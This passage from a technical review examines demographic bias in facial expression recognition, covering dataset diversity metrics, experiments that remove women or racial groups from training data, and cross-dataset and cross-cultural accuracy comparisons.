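where each p is one group's share of the pictures. The part inside the outer brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the group of a randomly chosen picture. The exponential converts this into the number of equally large groups that would be just as hard to guess. The result is 1 if everyone belongs to one group and n if all n groups are the same size.

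Of all the people recorded for CK+, including those not in the released set, 81% were Euro-American, 13% African-American and 6% from other groups. The entropy terms (−p ln p) are 0.171, 0.265 and 0.169, which add up to 0.605, and exp(0.605) is 1.83. CK+ is therefore about as diverse as a set with 1.83 equal groups, although it has three. Splitting the "other" 6% into two groups of 3% would raise the figure only to 1.91. By sex, the 69% to 31% split gives 1.86 out of a possible 2. JAFFE scores 1 by sex and KDEF scores 2.

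The score changes slowly near balance, so 1.86 looks better than it is. A set that is 90% women scores 1.38. The score also doesn't depend on the number of people, so 100 pictures of one woman and 100 of one man would score a perfect 2. It is highest when the groups are equal, which may not suit a product whose users are mostly old or mostly women.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *DSAP*, deal with this last limitation by comparing a dataset with any chosen population. Their similarity score is

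DS = 1 − ½(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

where p is a group's share of the dataset and q its share of the target population. For a product with equal numbers of male and female users, CK+ scores 1 − ½(0.19 + 0.19) = 0.81. If 69% of the users were women, it would score 1.

For stereotypical bias, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend Cramér's V:

V = √[(χ² / n) / min(|G| − 1, |Y| − 1)]

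Here n is the number of pictures, |G| the number of groups and |Y| the number of labels. χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over every combination of group and label, where the expected number is the group's total times the label's total, divided by n. V is 0 if group and label are unrelated and 1 if the link is as strong as possible.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures, 50 of women and 50 of men, and 50 of the faces are happy and 50 angry. If sex and expression were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 25 pictures. If there are instead 30 happy women, 20 happy men, 20 angry women and 30 angry men, each combination is off by 5 and adds 5² / 25 = 1 to χ². That gives χ² = 4 and V = √(4 / 100) = 0.2.

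AffectNet's V by sex is 0.19, almost the same as in this example. In the 2023 paper, the thresholds for weak, medium and strong associations between two groups are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Anger contributes about 46% of AffectNet's χ², although only 9% of the pictures show anger, and happiness contributes another 40%. A dataset can therefore have a low V overall and still have a large skew in a small class.

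### An audit of 20 datasets

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues started with 55 datasets and kept 20 that they could obtain and that contained real pictures labelled with the six basic emotions. Eleven came from laboratories, seven from internet searches and two from films or television.

Laboratory sets were the least diverse, internet sets were the most diverse, and film sets fell in between. Most laboratory sets except JAFFE had nearly equal numbers of women and men, but many covered only a narrow range of ages and races. KDEF, the Polish set WSEFEP and the Geneva set GEMEP each contained a single racial group. Even the three most diverse internet sets, ExpW, MMAFEDB and RAF-DB, were far from equal by race. Each had the diversity of at least 3.6 equal racial groups out of a possible seven. By age, each had the diversity of at least 5.7 equal groups out of nine.

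Most laboratory sets had almost no link between demographic group and expression label because every subject posed every expression, so a shortage of older people was the same in every class. CK, CK+, GEMEP and two other sets were exceptions because their subjects supplied only some of the expressions. In these five sets, age and race were linked to label as strongly as in the internet sets.

Datasets collected from the internet had more stereotypical bias overall, especially by sex. Most had weak or medium links between expression labels and sex, age and race. ExpW was one of the least biased datasets in the audit, but even it had some combinations that were much rarer than expected, including angry East Asian and Indian faces, surprised Indian faces and frightened people in their fifties.

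Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021), in *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*, found a similar pattern in the numbers across a broader collection of 130 emotion datasets, some of them audio recordings. Age and ethnic background were the most skewed, while sex was largely balanced. They also found that datasets report demographic information rarely and inconsistently, and often include little information about the annotators.

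### The cost of guessing who is in the pictures

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a classifier trained on FER2013 and CK+ without demographic labels for the individual pictures. The missing labels prevented its developers from analysing fairness, which was a fundamental barrier to certifying the system. They then used a program called FairFace to estimate each person's race, sex and age, and found that the faces were mostly white.

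The audit of 20 datasets also relied on FairFace. Its developers trained it on 108,501 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, labelled by paid online workers for apparent race, sex and age. It assigns each face to one of seven races, two sexes and nine age bands, with no category for people of mixed race or non-binary people. It estimates how a person looks to others, which can differ from how that person identifies.

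*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested FairFace on laboratory portraits with known labels. Its accuracy was 97% for sex, roughly 90% for race with the categories merged into four, and roughly 86% for age on one set of adult faces. FairFace was probably less accurate in the audit, because the audit used seven races and nine age bands, and small, blurry web pictures are harder to classify than portraits.

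Random errors shrink the measured differences between groups. If FairFace misclassifies 3% of women and 3% of men, any measured difference between the sexes would be about 94% of its true size, which hardly matters. Errors in race matter more. If a dataset contained only white people and FairFace put 5% of them in each of two other groups, the dataset would appear to have 1.48 effective groups instead of 1. Counts of small groups are the least accurate, because a few per cent of a large group, misclassified into a small one, can outnumber its real members.

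Errors that depend on the expression would be worse, because they could create a link between sex and expression that does not exist. If FairFace were more likely to mistake a man for a woman when he smiles, it would count too many women among the happy faces. The accuracy figures above do not rule this out. But FairFace marked 72% of the faces in AffectNet's angry class as male, and its errors would have to be very large to explain that imbalance.

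### Taking women out of the training set

An audit can describe an imbalance but not measure its harm. To do that, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues built training sets from AffectNet that differed only in their mix of sexes. Each set had about 117,000 pictures, with the same number of each expression. They trained a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network pretrained on general photographs, three times for each mix. They then measured its recall for women and men on AffectNet's test pictures and averaged the results.

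The table compares three of these sets.

| Training set | Happy women | Happy men | Other women | Other men | Recall for happy women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 27,120 | 27,120 | 31,565 | 31,565 | Over 0.85 |
| No women at all | 0 | 54,241 | 0 | 63,134 | Within about 0.10 of the balanced result |
| No women in the happy class | 0 | 54,241 | 31,565 | 31,565 | Under 0.4 |

The bottom two sets contain the same number of happy men and no happy women. The last set has 31,565 more pictures of women, but the network trained on it failed to recognize most happy women. Adding pictures of women only to the other classes did more harm than leaving women out.

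This happens because training minimizes the average loss. In the set with no women, sex carries no information about the label, so detecting it would not lower the loss. The network learns what a smile looks like on men, and women's smiles are similar enough for it to recognize. In the last set, 63% of the men and none of the women are labeled happy, so the network can lower its loss by detecting signs that a face is a woman's and reducing the probability of "happy" when it finds them.

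Recall for women's happy faces stayed above 0.85 once women made up more than a tenth of the happy class. Recall for anger declined steadily as representation fell. In an experiment that skewed happiness and anger in opposite directions, recall for anger was about 0.4 for both sexes when the set was balanced, about 0.6 for a sex that supplied all the angry faces, and about 0.1 for a sex that supplied none.

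A simplified calculation suggests why the happy and angry classes behave differently. Suppose women supply a tenth of the happy pictures. The set then has 5,424 happy women and 31,565 other women, so the odds that a woman's picture is labelled happy are 0.17 to 1. For men they are 1.55 to 1. An ideal classifier that used both sex and expression would multiply these odds by how many times more common the expression is in happy pictures than in others. If a broad smile is 50 times as common, the odds for a smiling woman become 8.6 to 1, so she is still labelled correctly. If an expression is only 3 times as common, the odds are 0.5 to 1 for a woman and 4.6 to 1 for a man, so the same expression gets different labels. Most happy faces have an obvious smile, but angry faces are often ambiguous, so even a moderate skew changes how they are labelled. With no women in the class, the starting odds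 for a woman are zero, and they stay at zero however broad her smile.

Skewing two classes in the same direction had a wider effect. Removing women from both the happy and angry classes also made the network overuse the other labels for women. Recall for those classes rose, because a network that predicts "happy" and "angry" less often for women will predict "sad" or "neutral" more often.

### The 2024 follow-up

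In 2024, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues repeated the experiment for all seven classes, with 88 training sets and three runs for each. The table gives women's recall minus men's at the two extremes.

| What the researchers changed | Gap measured for | No women | No men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class | Average of all classes | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Anger only | Anger | −0.44 | +0.47 |
| Neutral only | Neutral | −0.69 | +0.76 |

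The largest gap from removing one sex from every emotion class was −0.24, for anger when the training set had no women. Removing men had less effect than removing women. Skewing the sex ratio for happiness alone produced gaps of up to about 0.6 in either direction, and doing so for disgust, fear, sadness or surprise alone produced gaps of 0.2 to 0.5. Most of each gap came from lower recall for the missing sex, with little gain for the other.

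The test set has about 500 pictures for each expression. If women make up 28% of the angry test faces, as they do in training, about 140 of those faces are women's, and the standard error of the gap is about 5 points. The figures of −0.24 and −0.44 are far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a few points in a single class could be.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022), reported gaps of up to 29% on the web dataset FER+, but also a range of moderate skews that did not seem to affect the model. The 2024 experiments found no such range, possibly because their training sets were larger, with 117,375 pictures compared with 9,475 in the earlier work. A larger set gives a network more chances to learn a weak pattern and gives researchers a better chance of detecting its effect.

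AffectNet is less skewed than these extremes. Linear interpolation between the two anger results gives a gap of about −0.19 when women make up 28% of the angry faces. The actual gap may be smaller, because the effects tended to be steepest at the extremes, but the network would still miss noticeably more angry women than angry men.

FairFace's errors also mean that a set described as having "no women" may have contained some. If FairFace labels each sex correctly 97% of the time on AffectNet, about 2,400 of the 54,241 happy faces it labelled male were women's. A few thousand women's faces may therefore have remained in the "men only" set and helped the network classify women's faces in the test. They would not have been typical, though, since FairFace labelled them male.

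An earlier experiment suggests that removing a whole sex from the training data is sometimes more harmful. In *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) trained a simpler network from scratch. They measured disparity for each class as 1 minus the ratio of the lower recall to the higher, so recalls of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.25, and averaged this over the classes.

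| Training set | AffectNet disparity by sex | FER+ disparity by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix, similar size | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| Equal numbers of each sex in every class | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| Men only | 0.185 | 0.223 |
| Women only | 0.242 | 0.241 |

On both datasets, training on one sex at least doubled the disparity compared with the balanced set. On AffectNet, men-only training produced only slightly more disparity than the original mix, which has as many women as men but in which sex is correlated with the labels. On FER+, where that correlation is weaker, men-only training produced more than twice the disparity of the original mix. The 2024 result may therefore depend partly on the network's earlier training on general photographs, which presumably included many women and men.

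### Does the result hold for race and skin colour?

If race works like sex, leaving a racial group out of a large, varied dataset should do little harm, while linking a group to particular labels should do a lot. The published experiments mostly test leaving a group out, and the effect they find depends on the dataset's size and type.

Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023), in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, varied the share of one race at a time in the training data while keeping equal numbers of the others. They used AffectNet and CAFE, a set of photographs of children posing expressions, with race reported by the children or their families. The CAFE training set had five children from each of the other groups and between zero and ten from the group under study. The F1 score for that group rose by 27.2 points on average as its numbers approached those of the others, then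 levelled off.

This is a large effect, but the experiment was tiny. Without the group under study, the network trained on only 20 children. Adding five from that group gave it a quarter more children, which would probably have helped whatever their race. The test set had 222 pictures, perhaps 30 of them of Latino children. One fairness measure, which compares how often the model gives each label to each race, also moved closer to balance. A stricter measure, which takes errors into account, showed no consistent trend.

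On AffectNet, the researchers used 3,500 pictures of each of the other races and between zero and 7,000 of the race under study. The F1 score for that race stayed at around 55%, with no visible trend. A smaller version with 50 pictures per race also showed no trend, but its F1 score averaged 15.2%, so the network had learned too little for the racial mix of its training data to matter.

In the large experiment, a network trained on 21,000 varied web pictures of other races seemed to handle a missing race about as well as a network trained on men handles women. The experiment could also have missed a real effect. Fan and colleagues used FairFace to label race in AffectNet, and in a sample they checked, its guesses seemed accurate for white, Black, Latino and East Asian faces but less so for the other groups. Only 12 people annotated AffectNet, and most pictures had only one annotator. When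 two annotators labelled the same pictures, they agreed on 51% of the neutral faces and 80% of the happy ones. If the annotators misread some races more often than others, changing the number of pictures of each race would not correct their labels.

The 2022 study by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found that balancing the data by race did not reduce racial disparity. A classifier trained on a version of AffectNet with equal numbers of each race in every class had a disparity of 0.297 and an accuracy of 45.7%, compared with 0.284 and 48.4% for one trained on an ordinary sample of similar size. Enlarging the sample without changing its mix did reduce disparity, from 0.422 with 2,839 pictures to 0.268 with all 283,901.

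But the measure is too coarse to settle the question. It compares every race with whichever race has the highest recall, so chance differences push it above zero even if the classifier is equally accurate for all races. Fan and colleagues estimate that Southeast Asian faces make up about 1.4% of AffectNet's training pictures. If the 4,000 test pictures have the same mix, they include about 56 such faces, or seven for each of the eight expressions. With only seven faces, one more correct answer raises recall for that expression by 14 percentage points.

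Skin colour and sex both seem to matter in small laboratory datasets. *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (Deuschel, Finzel and Rieger, 2020) combined CK+ with videos of 21 actors and trained networks to detect action units. Each training set had 37 people, and the test set had ten women and ten men.

| Training set | F1 on women | F1 on men |
|---|---|---|
| 37 women | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 37 men | 0.44 | 0.55 |
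| 37 people of both sexes | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The network scored 11 points lower on women when trained only on men than when trained only on women. Training only on women did not lower the score on men, and training on both sexes gave the best score on men. The researchers suggest that the women may have varied more in appearance, which would make them better training examples for everyone. In one possible example, maps of the pixels that influenced the network showed that the men-only network treated a woman's fringe as evidence against raised inner brows. With ten people in each test group, one or two difficult faces could account for several points of any difference.

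To test the effect of skin colour, the researchers trained a network on 104 light-skinned people. It scored 0.63 on light-skinned test subjects and 0.55 on 19 people with darker skin. This is weaker evidence than the results for sex, because the researchers had too few dark-skinned people to train a second network for comparison. The gap could come from the lack of dark-skinned people in the training data, or from differences between the test groups in video quality or strength of expression.

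These results are consistent if the number of people in a dataset matters more than the group they belong to. A network trained on 20 children or 37 adults learns something new from each added kind of face, while one trained on tens of thousands of web pictures has already learned from many kinds, so leaving out one group changes less. Developers who train on JAFFE, CK+ or KDEF are working with small datasets like the first.

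None of these experiments removed one race from a single expression class, so the more harmful effect found for sex remains largely untested for race. Web datasets do contain links between race and expression, though they are weaker than those for sex. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found fewer angry East Asian faces than expected in both AffectNet and FER+, and fewer surprised Indian faces in FER+. A network could learn these links, as it does for sex, and become less likely to label an East Asian face angry. This would be hard to measure because the affected combinations of race and expression have the fewest test pictures.

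## Tests across datasets and populations

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues removed women from AffectNet and kept the rest of the dataset the same. By contrast, when a classifier trained on KDEF is used in Osaka, the people, cameras, posing and perhaps the meaning of the labels all differ from the training data. A cross-dataset test gives a fair idea of how far accuracy can fall in such cases, but finding out why takes more careful comparisons.

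### Between JAFFE, CK+ and KDEF

In *Effects of cultural characteristics on building an emotion classifier*, da Silva and Pedrini (2015) trained classifiers on CK+, JAFFE, the Greek set MUG and the Turkish set Bosphorus, and tested each classifier on all four. They divided each face into a nine-by-nine grid and measured the directions of the edges in each cell. A support vector machine, which finds the boundaries that best separate classes, then classified each face as one of the six basic emotions, with no neutral class.

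Later researchers used neural networks and usually included neutral as an expression. In *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*, Suresh, Yeo and Ong took a ResNet50 already trained to recognise people, trained it on each of 12 datasets in turn and tested it on the other 11. In *Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning Approaches Applied to Facial Expressions Recognition* (2024), Randellini, Rigutini and Saccà added altered copies and computer-generated faces to KDEF's 980 frontal pictures, and trained four networks on the result. *Deep Multi-Facial Patches Aggregation Network For Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) describes a network that processes patches of the face separately and then combines them.

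| Training set | Test set | Study and method | Accuracy on the training set's own test pictures | Accuracy on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | CK+ | da Silva and Pedrini, edge directions | 80.5% | 48.2% |
| JAFFE | CK+ | Suresh and colleagues, ResNet50 | 90.9% | 35.0% |
| JAFFE | KDEF | Suresh and colleagues, ResNet50 | 90.9% | 33.7% |
| CK+ | JAFFE | da Silva and Pedrini, edge directions | 84.1% | 42.3% |
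| CK+ | JAFFE | Suresh and colleagues, ResNet50 | 90.9% | 24.5% |
| CK+ | JAFFE | *Deep Multi-Facial Patches Aggregation Network For Facial Expression Recognition*, patch network | 98.1% | 62.0% |
| CK+ | KDEF | Suresh and colleagues, ResNet50 | 90.9% | 54.3% |
| KDEF | JAFFE | Suresh and colleagues, ResNet50 | 89.8% | 35.5% |
| KDEF | JAFFE | Randellini and colleagues, best of 16 combinations | not reported | 47.6% |
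| KDEF | CK+ | Suresh and colleagues, ResNet50 | 89.8% | 82.3% |
| KDEF | CK+ | Randellini and colleagues, best of 16 combinations | not reported | 86.2% |

The patch network's 98.1% comes from an earlier paper, *Deep Multi-Facial patches Aggregation Network for Expression Classification from Face Images* (2019), and was apparently measured on CK+.

Most of these classifiers labelled between a quarter and a little over half of the other dataset's pictures correctly. The exception was training on KDEF and testing on CK+, which worked well in both studies. In the other direction, ResNet50 trained on CK+ scored only 54.3% on KDEF. Both sets show mostly white people posing under good lighting, so race probably doesn't explain much of this gap. A likelier reason is that CK+ was strictly selected, which left easy test pictures, while KDEF includes every actor's attempt. CK+ also supplied fewer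 training pictures than KDEF, 345 compared with 784.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy on another dataset and still do poorly on some emotions. In the best run by Randellini and colleagues, a network trained on KDEF correctly labelled 90.4% of the faces in CK+, but only 38% of the angry faces and 48% of the fearful ones.

The same researchers reported 98.0% when they pooled all three datasets with the altered and generated pictures and split the pool into five folds. Each KDEF photograph had five altered copies. If they assigned pictures to folds at random, nearly every KDEF test picture had a close copy in the training set, because the chance that all five copies were in the same fold as the original was 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The pooled score is therefore weak evidence of performance on new people, and the 86.2% and 47.6% are much more informative.

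The results for JAFFE are the lowest and the least precise. Suresh and colleagues tested on only 22 JAFFE pictures, so each picture changes the score by about 4.5 percentage points. A score near 50% on 22 independent pictures has a standard error of about 11 points. Repeating the training five times does not reduce this error, because the test pictures stay the same. The 24.5% score for training on CK+ and testing on JAFFE means five or six correct answers, while guessing would give about three.

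The choice of comparison score is a bigger problem. The researchers split JAFFE into training and test pictures themselves and did not describe keeping each woman's pictures together, so the 90.9% probably measures recognition of new pictures of familiar women. ResNet50 trained on the 11 other datasets combined scored 51.8% on JAFFE, about the same as some convolutional networks score on JAFFE women who were not in their training data. Other methods do better on unseen women, and da Silva and Pedrini list ten published results, ranging from 63% to 93%, from tests that held out one woman at a time. The drop caused by changing datasets could therefore be close to zero or as much as 40 points, depending on which score is the right reference.

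### Japanese faces or one Japanese dataset?

A low score on JAFFE might come from the women's faces, the way Japanese people pose, or something about the photographs. da Silva and Pedrini argued for a cultural effect because classifiers trained on CK+ and MUG did poorly on other Western sets but even worse on JAFFE. Their full results allow a rough check of this explanation.

| Trained on | Tested on CK+ | Tested on MUG | Tested on Bosphorus | Tested on JAFFE |
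|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | 84.1% | 47.8% | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| MUG | 45.6% | 81.0% | 53.8% | 32.4% |
| Bosphorus | 57.6% | 56.6% | 63.3% | 36.2% |
| JAFFE | 48.2% | 32.9% | 30.0% | 80.5% |

A classifier's drop on another dataset is the gap between its score there and the score of a classifier trained on that dataset. Between CK+ and MUG, the drop is 33 points in one direction and 39 in the other, an average of 36. When the same two classifiers are tested on JAFFE, the drops are 38 and 48 points, an average of 43. Both averages include the effects of a new camera, room and set of labels, but only the second includes a move from Western to Japanese faces. The 7-point difference between the averages is therefore a better estimate of the population effect than the whole drop of 43.

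The estimate depends heavily on the datasets and the method. Including Bosphorus raises it to 18 points, partly because classifiers trained on Bosphorus score only 63.3%, which leaves less room for a drop. The same calculation for CK+ and KDEF with the ResNet50 figures gives an average drop of 22 points between the two Western sets and 61 points on JAFFE, a difference of 39 points. Some individual results also show the opposite pattern. For example, a classifier trained on ten Japanese women did slightly better on CK+ (48.2%) than one trained on MUG's mostly white subjects (45.6%).

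The method accounts for much of the loss in accuracy even between Western sets. *Recognition of facial expressions based on salient geometric features* (2016) reports 83.1% for training on CK+ and testing on MUG, and 81.7% for the reverse, compared with 47.8% and 45.6% in the earlier study. Its classifier used triangles formed by facial landmarks, which depend on the positions of the features and not directly on lighting or skin texture. The grid of edge directions is sensitive to cropping because its cells are only about 11 pixels wide, so a small shift can move the corner of the mouth into the next cell. Da Silva and Pedrini used the supplied landmarks to crop the Western sets but cropped JAFFE by hand because it had none, and that alone may have lowered its scores.

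The errors on particular emotions do not support a simple cultural explanation either. When da Silva and Pedrini trained a classifier on CK+ and MUG together, it recognised 83% of JAFFE's surprised faces but only 16% of its sad ones, and they suggested that surprise must be universal. When they trained on JAFFE and tested on the Western sets, the classifier recognised 67% of sad faces, the highest rate for any of the six emotions, and they suggested that sadness might be universal. If Japanese and Western people show sadness in the same way, it is hard to see why a classifier should recognise it well only when trained on JAFFE. The difference arises partly because the JAFFE-trained classifier overused the label "sad", giving it to 117 pictures, of which 51 were actually sad.

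Results on GEMEP, the Geneva set of ten actors from a single racial group, are another reason for caution, because they show that a drop as large as JAFFE's can occur without a change from Western to Asian faces. Suresh and colleagues found that ResNet50 scored 83.1% on GEMEP when trained on it, but 34.6% when trained on the 11 other datasets. That drop of 48.5 points is larger than JAFFE's 39.1. Both sets have at most ten people, who chose how to pose. The comparison is imperfect because the GEMEP test pictures are frames sampled from videos, and some may show the face between expressions.

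### What larger training sets change

Networks trained on large web datasets usually do better on new datasets, including JAFFE. The ResNet50 networks in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* averaged 76.4% accuracy on the datasets they had trained on and 42.0% on the others, across 12 test sets. Training on 11 datasets and testing on the twelfth raised the average on unseen datasets to 65.6%. Across the experiments, each tenfold increase in training pictures went with a gain of 10.2 percentage points in accuracy (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 11.7). The large datasets also came from the web and were more varied, so this gain combines the effects of size and variety.

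Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*. They converted 24 datasets to aligned greyscale pictures of the same size, trained each of two networks five times on every dataset, and tested all 240 resulting networks on every dataset. The table gives the average F1 score on the training dataset and on the 23 others.

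| Training dataset | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the 23 others |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| FER2013 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| RAF-DB | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| KDEF | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| CK+ | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| JAFFE | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Choosing a training set by its score on its own pictures would favour CK+ or KDEF from this list, but AffectNet did much better on other datasets. It scored higher on them than on its own test pictures because those are unusually hard to classify. KDEF did as well as RAF-DB with far fewer pictures, but 15 of the 24 datasets came from controlled recordings, mostly posed, so the average favours posed training sets. Web datasets may also share pictures, which would raise their scores.

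To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided the score of a network trained on dataset A and tested on B by the score of one trained and tested on B:

paired similarity = F1(A → B) / F1(B → B)

A value near 1 means that B's own pictures would add little to training. Training on KDEF gave values above 0.90 on the Dutch set RaFD and the Polish set WSEFEP. All three are posed laboratory sets of mostly white people, so changing only the laboratory and the individuals can have a small effect. *A Deeper Look at Facial Expression Dataset Bias* (2019) similarly argues for using the percentage drop from within-dataset to cross-dataset performance instead of raw accuracy.

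The ratio can overstate transfer when networks trained on the test dataset itself score poorly, and understate it when their scores are inflated. From AffectNet to JAFFE, Gaya-Morey and colleagues found a ratio above 0.90, while figures from Suresh and colleagues give 45.5 / 90.9, or 0.50. The transfer scores were fairly similar, since a ratio above 0.90 implies an F1 score of at least 0.55 on JAFFE, compared with Suresh and colleagues' 45.5% accuracy. The ratios differ mainly because networks trained on JAFFE itself reached an F1 score of 0.61 in the first study and 90.9% accuracy in the second.

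Recent models can also lose accuracy when they are trained on one web dataset and tested on another. Jamróz and colleagues trained the POSTER++ network on RAF-DB, and it scored 92% on that dataset but 49% on AffectNet and 52% on ExpW. When trained on AffectNet, it scored higher on RAF-DB (75%) than on AffectNet itself (67%).

The mix of expressions explains part of this rise. RAF-DB has many happy faces, whereas AffectNet's test pictures are evenly divided among the expressions. A classifier that recognises 90% of happy faces and 50% of each of the six other classes would have an accuracy of (90 + 6 × 50) / 7, or 56%, on an evenly divided test. If 39% of the test faces were happy, as in RAF-DB's training set, its accuracy would be 0.39 × 90 + 0.61 × 50, or 66%, and the ten-point gain would come entirely from the mix. In the actual test, POSTER++'s F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.63 while its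 accuracy rose.

### Western and Taiwanese faces

Li and colleagues designed their experiment to compare populations, whereas the experiments so far compare datasets that happen to show different ones. They chose two Western sets, KDEF and RaFD, and two Taiwanese sets, all posed under similar conditions. Chen and colleagues' Taiwanese set shows 29 professional performers aged 19 to 67, and Tu and colleagues' shows 20 young and 41 older adults. Li and colleagues tested two programs, FaceReader and DeepFace. DeepFace's developers had trained its expression network on FER2013. KDEF therefore served as a test set here, and the results don't show how classifiers trained on it perform.

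The researchers kept only pictures on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. Very few disgusted or fearful faces met this requirement, and the Taiwanese sets had no ratings for neutral faces, so the final sample was 706 pictures of angry, happy, sad and surprised faces. The researchers ran FaceReader's general model on the Western faces and its East Asian model on the Taiwanese ones.

| | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, Taiwanese | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, Taiwanese |
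|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 98.2% | 64.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Happy | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Sad | 100% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| All pictures | 99.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 76.5% |
| Average of the four emotions | 99.6% | 78.0% | 83.2% | 65.8% |

Both programs were 10.6 points less accurate on the Taiwanese pictures, with the largest drops for anger and sadness. The researchers concluded that the programs measure happiness accurately across races and that psychologists can still use them to study positive emotions in different cultures. That is reasonable for FaceReader, which recognised 95.5% of the happy Taiwanese faces, but it overstates DeepFace's accuracy. DeepFace's accuracy on happiness fell by 11.5 points, slightly more than its overall accuracy, and it recognised only 74.1% of the happy faces in Tu's set.

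The last row weights the four emotions equally. The gap is wider than in the row above, at 22 points for FaceReader and 17 for DeepFace. Happy faces, which both programs classify most accurately, make up 58% of the Taiwanese pictures but only 41% of the Western ones, so they raise the Taiwanese scores more in the row above. Equal weighting can also reverse a comparison between single datasets. DeepFace scored 81.8% on Chen's Taiwanese set and 80.7% on RaFD, but 70.6% and 78.5% with the four emotions weighted equally.

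Age works in the opposite direction, because only the Taiwanese sets include older adults and both programs did worse on older faces. FaceReader correctly classified 91.8% of the young Taiwanese faces and 77.3% of the older ones, and DeepFace 79.9% and 61.0%. Without the older people, and with the four emotions weighted equally, accuracy is 85.1% for FaceReader and 71.3% for DeepFace. This leaves gaps of 14 and 12 points to the Western faces, close to the original 10.6 because the two confounds happened to partly cancel each other.

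Some of the remaining gap may come from the labels. A picture from KDEF or RaFD passed only if at least 90% of more than 270 individual raters agreed on its emotion. Tu's set had only four average ratings per picture, one for each combination of sex and age group, so a picture passed if all four averages were highest for the same emotion. An average can be highest for sadness even if many members of the group saw something else, so some of Tu's pictures may be less clear than KDEF's. FaceReader averaged 87% across the four emotions on Chen's set and 61% on Tu's. That 26-point difference between two Taiwanese sets is larger than the 22-point gap between the Taiwanese and Western pictures, although the many older people in Tu's set probably account for part of it.

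The gaps remained when the researchers kept only pictures with complete agreement. FaceReader was right on 85% of the Taiwanese faces and 100% of the Western ones, and DeepFace on 71% and 87%, respectively. Unclear labels are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, although the caveat about Tu's averages still applies. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the result, because they treated pictures as independent when many show the same people.

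Li and colleagues think the programs were trained on too few East Asian faces. They reject facial bone structure as an explanation because both programs were equally accurate on men and women, even though men's features are generally more pronounced. This argument is weak, since developers presumably train on plenty of both sexes, and a program can learn to handle a difference that its training data contains. The researchers' own explanation is plausible for DeepFace but harder to apply to FaceReader, because its East Asian model was supposed to address this shortage. Nobody can tell whether that model helped a little or was worse than the general one without running both models on both sets of faces.

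### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call the requirement that Li and colleagues tested measurement invariance. An instrument has it if the same thing produces the same reading whoever is being measured. For an emotion classifier, this means that for every expression e, every possible label k and any two groups,

P(label k | expression e, group 1) = P(label k | expression e, group 2)

The formula resembles Chen and Joo's definition of unbiased annotation, except that it applies to the program's output and not to human labels.

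A classifier that recognises an emotion less reliably in one population can make cultures appear to differ when they do not. Suppose a psychologist films a Taiwanese group and a Dutch group, and people in both look sad in 20% of the pictures. If FaceReader recognises 58.7% of the sad Taiwanese faces and all the sad Dutch ones, and never mistakes another expression for sadness, it will label 11.7% of the Taiwanese pictures and 20% of the Dutch ones as sad. The psychologist might then conclude that the Taiwanese participants hid their sadness, and this conclusion might go unquestioned because it fits a common belief about East Asian cultures.

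Equal accuracy is not enough to meet the requirement. A program could be right on 80% of the angry faces in both groups but call the other 20% neutral in one group and sad in the other. The psychologist would then see more sadness in the second group even if there were no real difference. If users know the error rates for each group, and those rates stay the same, they can correct for them. In the earlier example, dividing 11.7% by 0.587 gives the true 20%. Li and colleagues recommend that users first check a program on a small sample of their own pictures, which would supply these rates.

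The formula also depends on what counts as the same expression. If it means the same muscle movements, a program passes when it gives a Japanese and an American smile the same label, even if Japanese viewers would call one of them much stronger. If it means the emotion that people from the subject's own culture see, the program may have to label the same movement differently in different places. Li and colleagues used the second definition, relying on human ratings collected for each dataset, so part of the gap they found may reflect differences in how cultures read faces.

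### Contempt, anger and disgust in three cultures

Posed studio pictures keep the comparison controlled but leave out most of daily life. In *Investigating the Role of Culture on Negative Emotion Expressions in the Wild*, Hughson, Javadi and colleagues (2021) collected 257 short YouTube clips showing contempt, anger or disgust (108 North American, 75 Persian and 74 Filipino). Annotators labelled the clips from their own culture. The researchers used OpenFace to measure the strength of facial action units in each frame and trained a support vector machine on these measurements. Random guessing among the three emotions would be right a third of the time.

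| Trained on | Tested on North American clips | Tested on Persian clips | Tested on Filipino clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 66% | 40% | 36% |
| Persian | 47% | 37% | 40% |
| Filipino | 36% | 30% | 39% |

The North American classifier scored 66% on North American clips but 36% and 40% on the other cultures' clips. The Persian and Filipino classifiers, however, were barely better than guessing even on clips from their own cultures, and the North American classifier did slightly better on the Persian clips than the Persian one did. If no classifier works on the Persian clips, the low scores there show that the clips are difficult for this method, but not that the difficulty comes from training on another culture.

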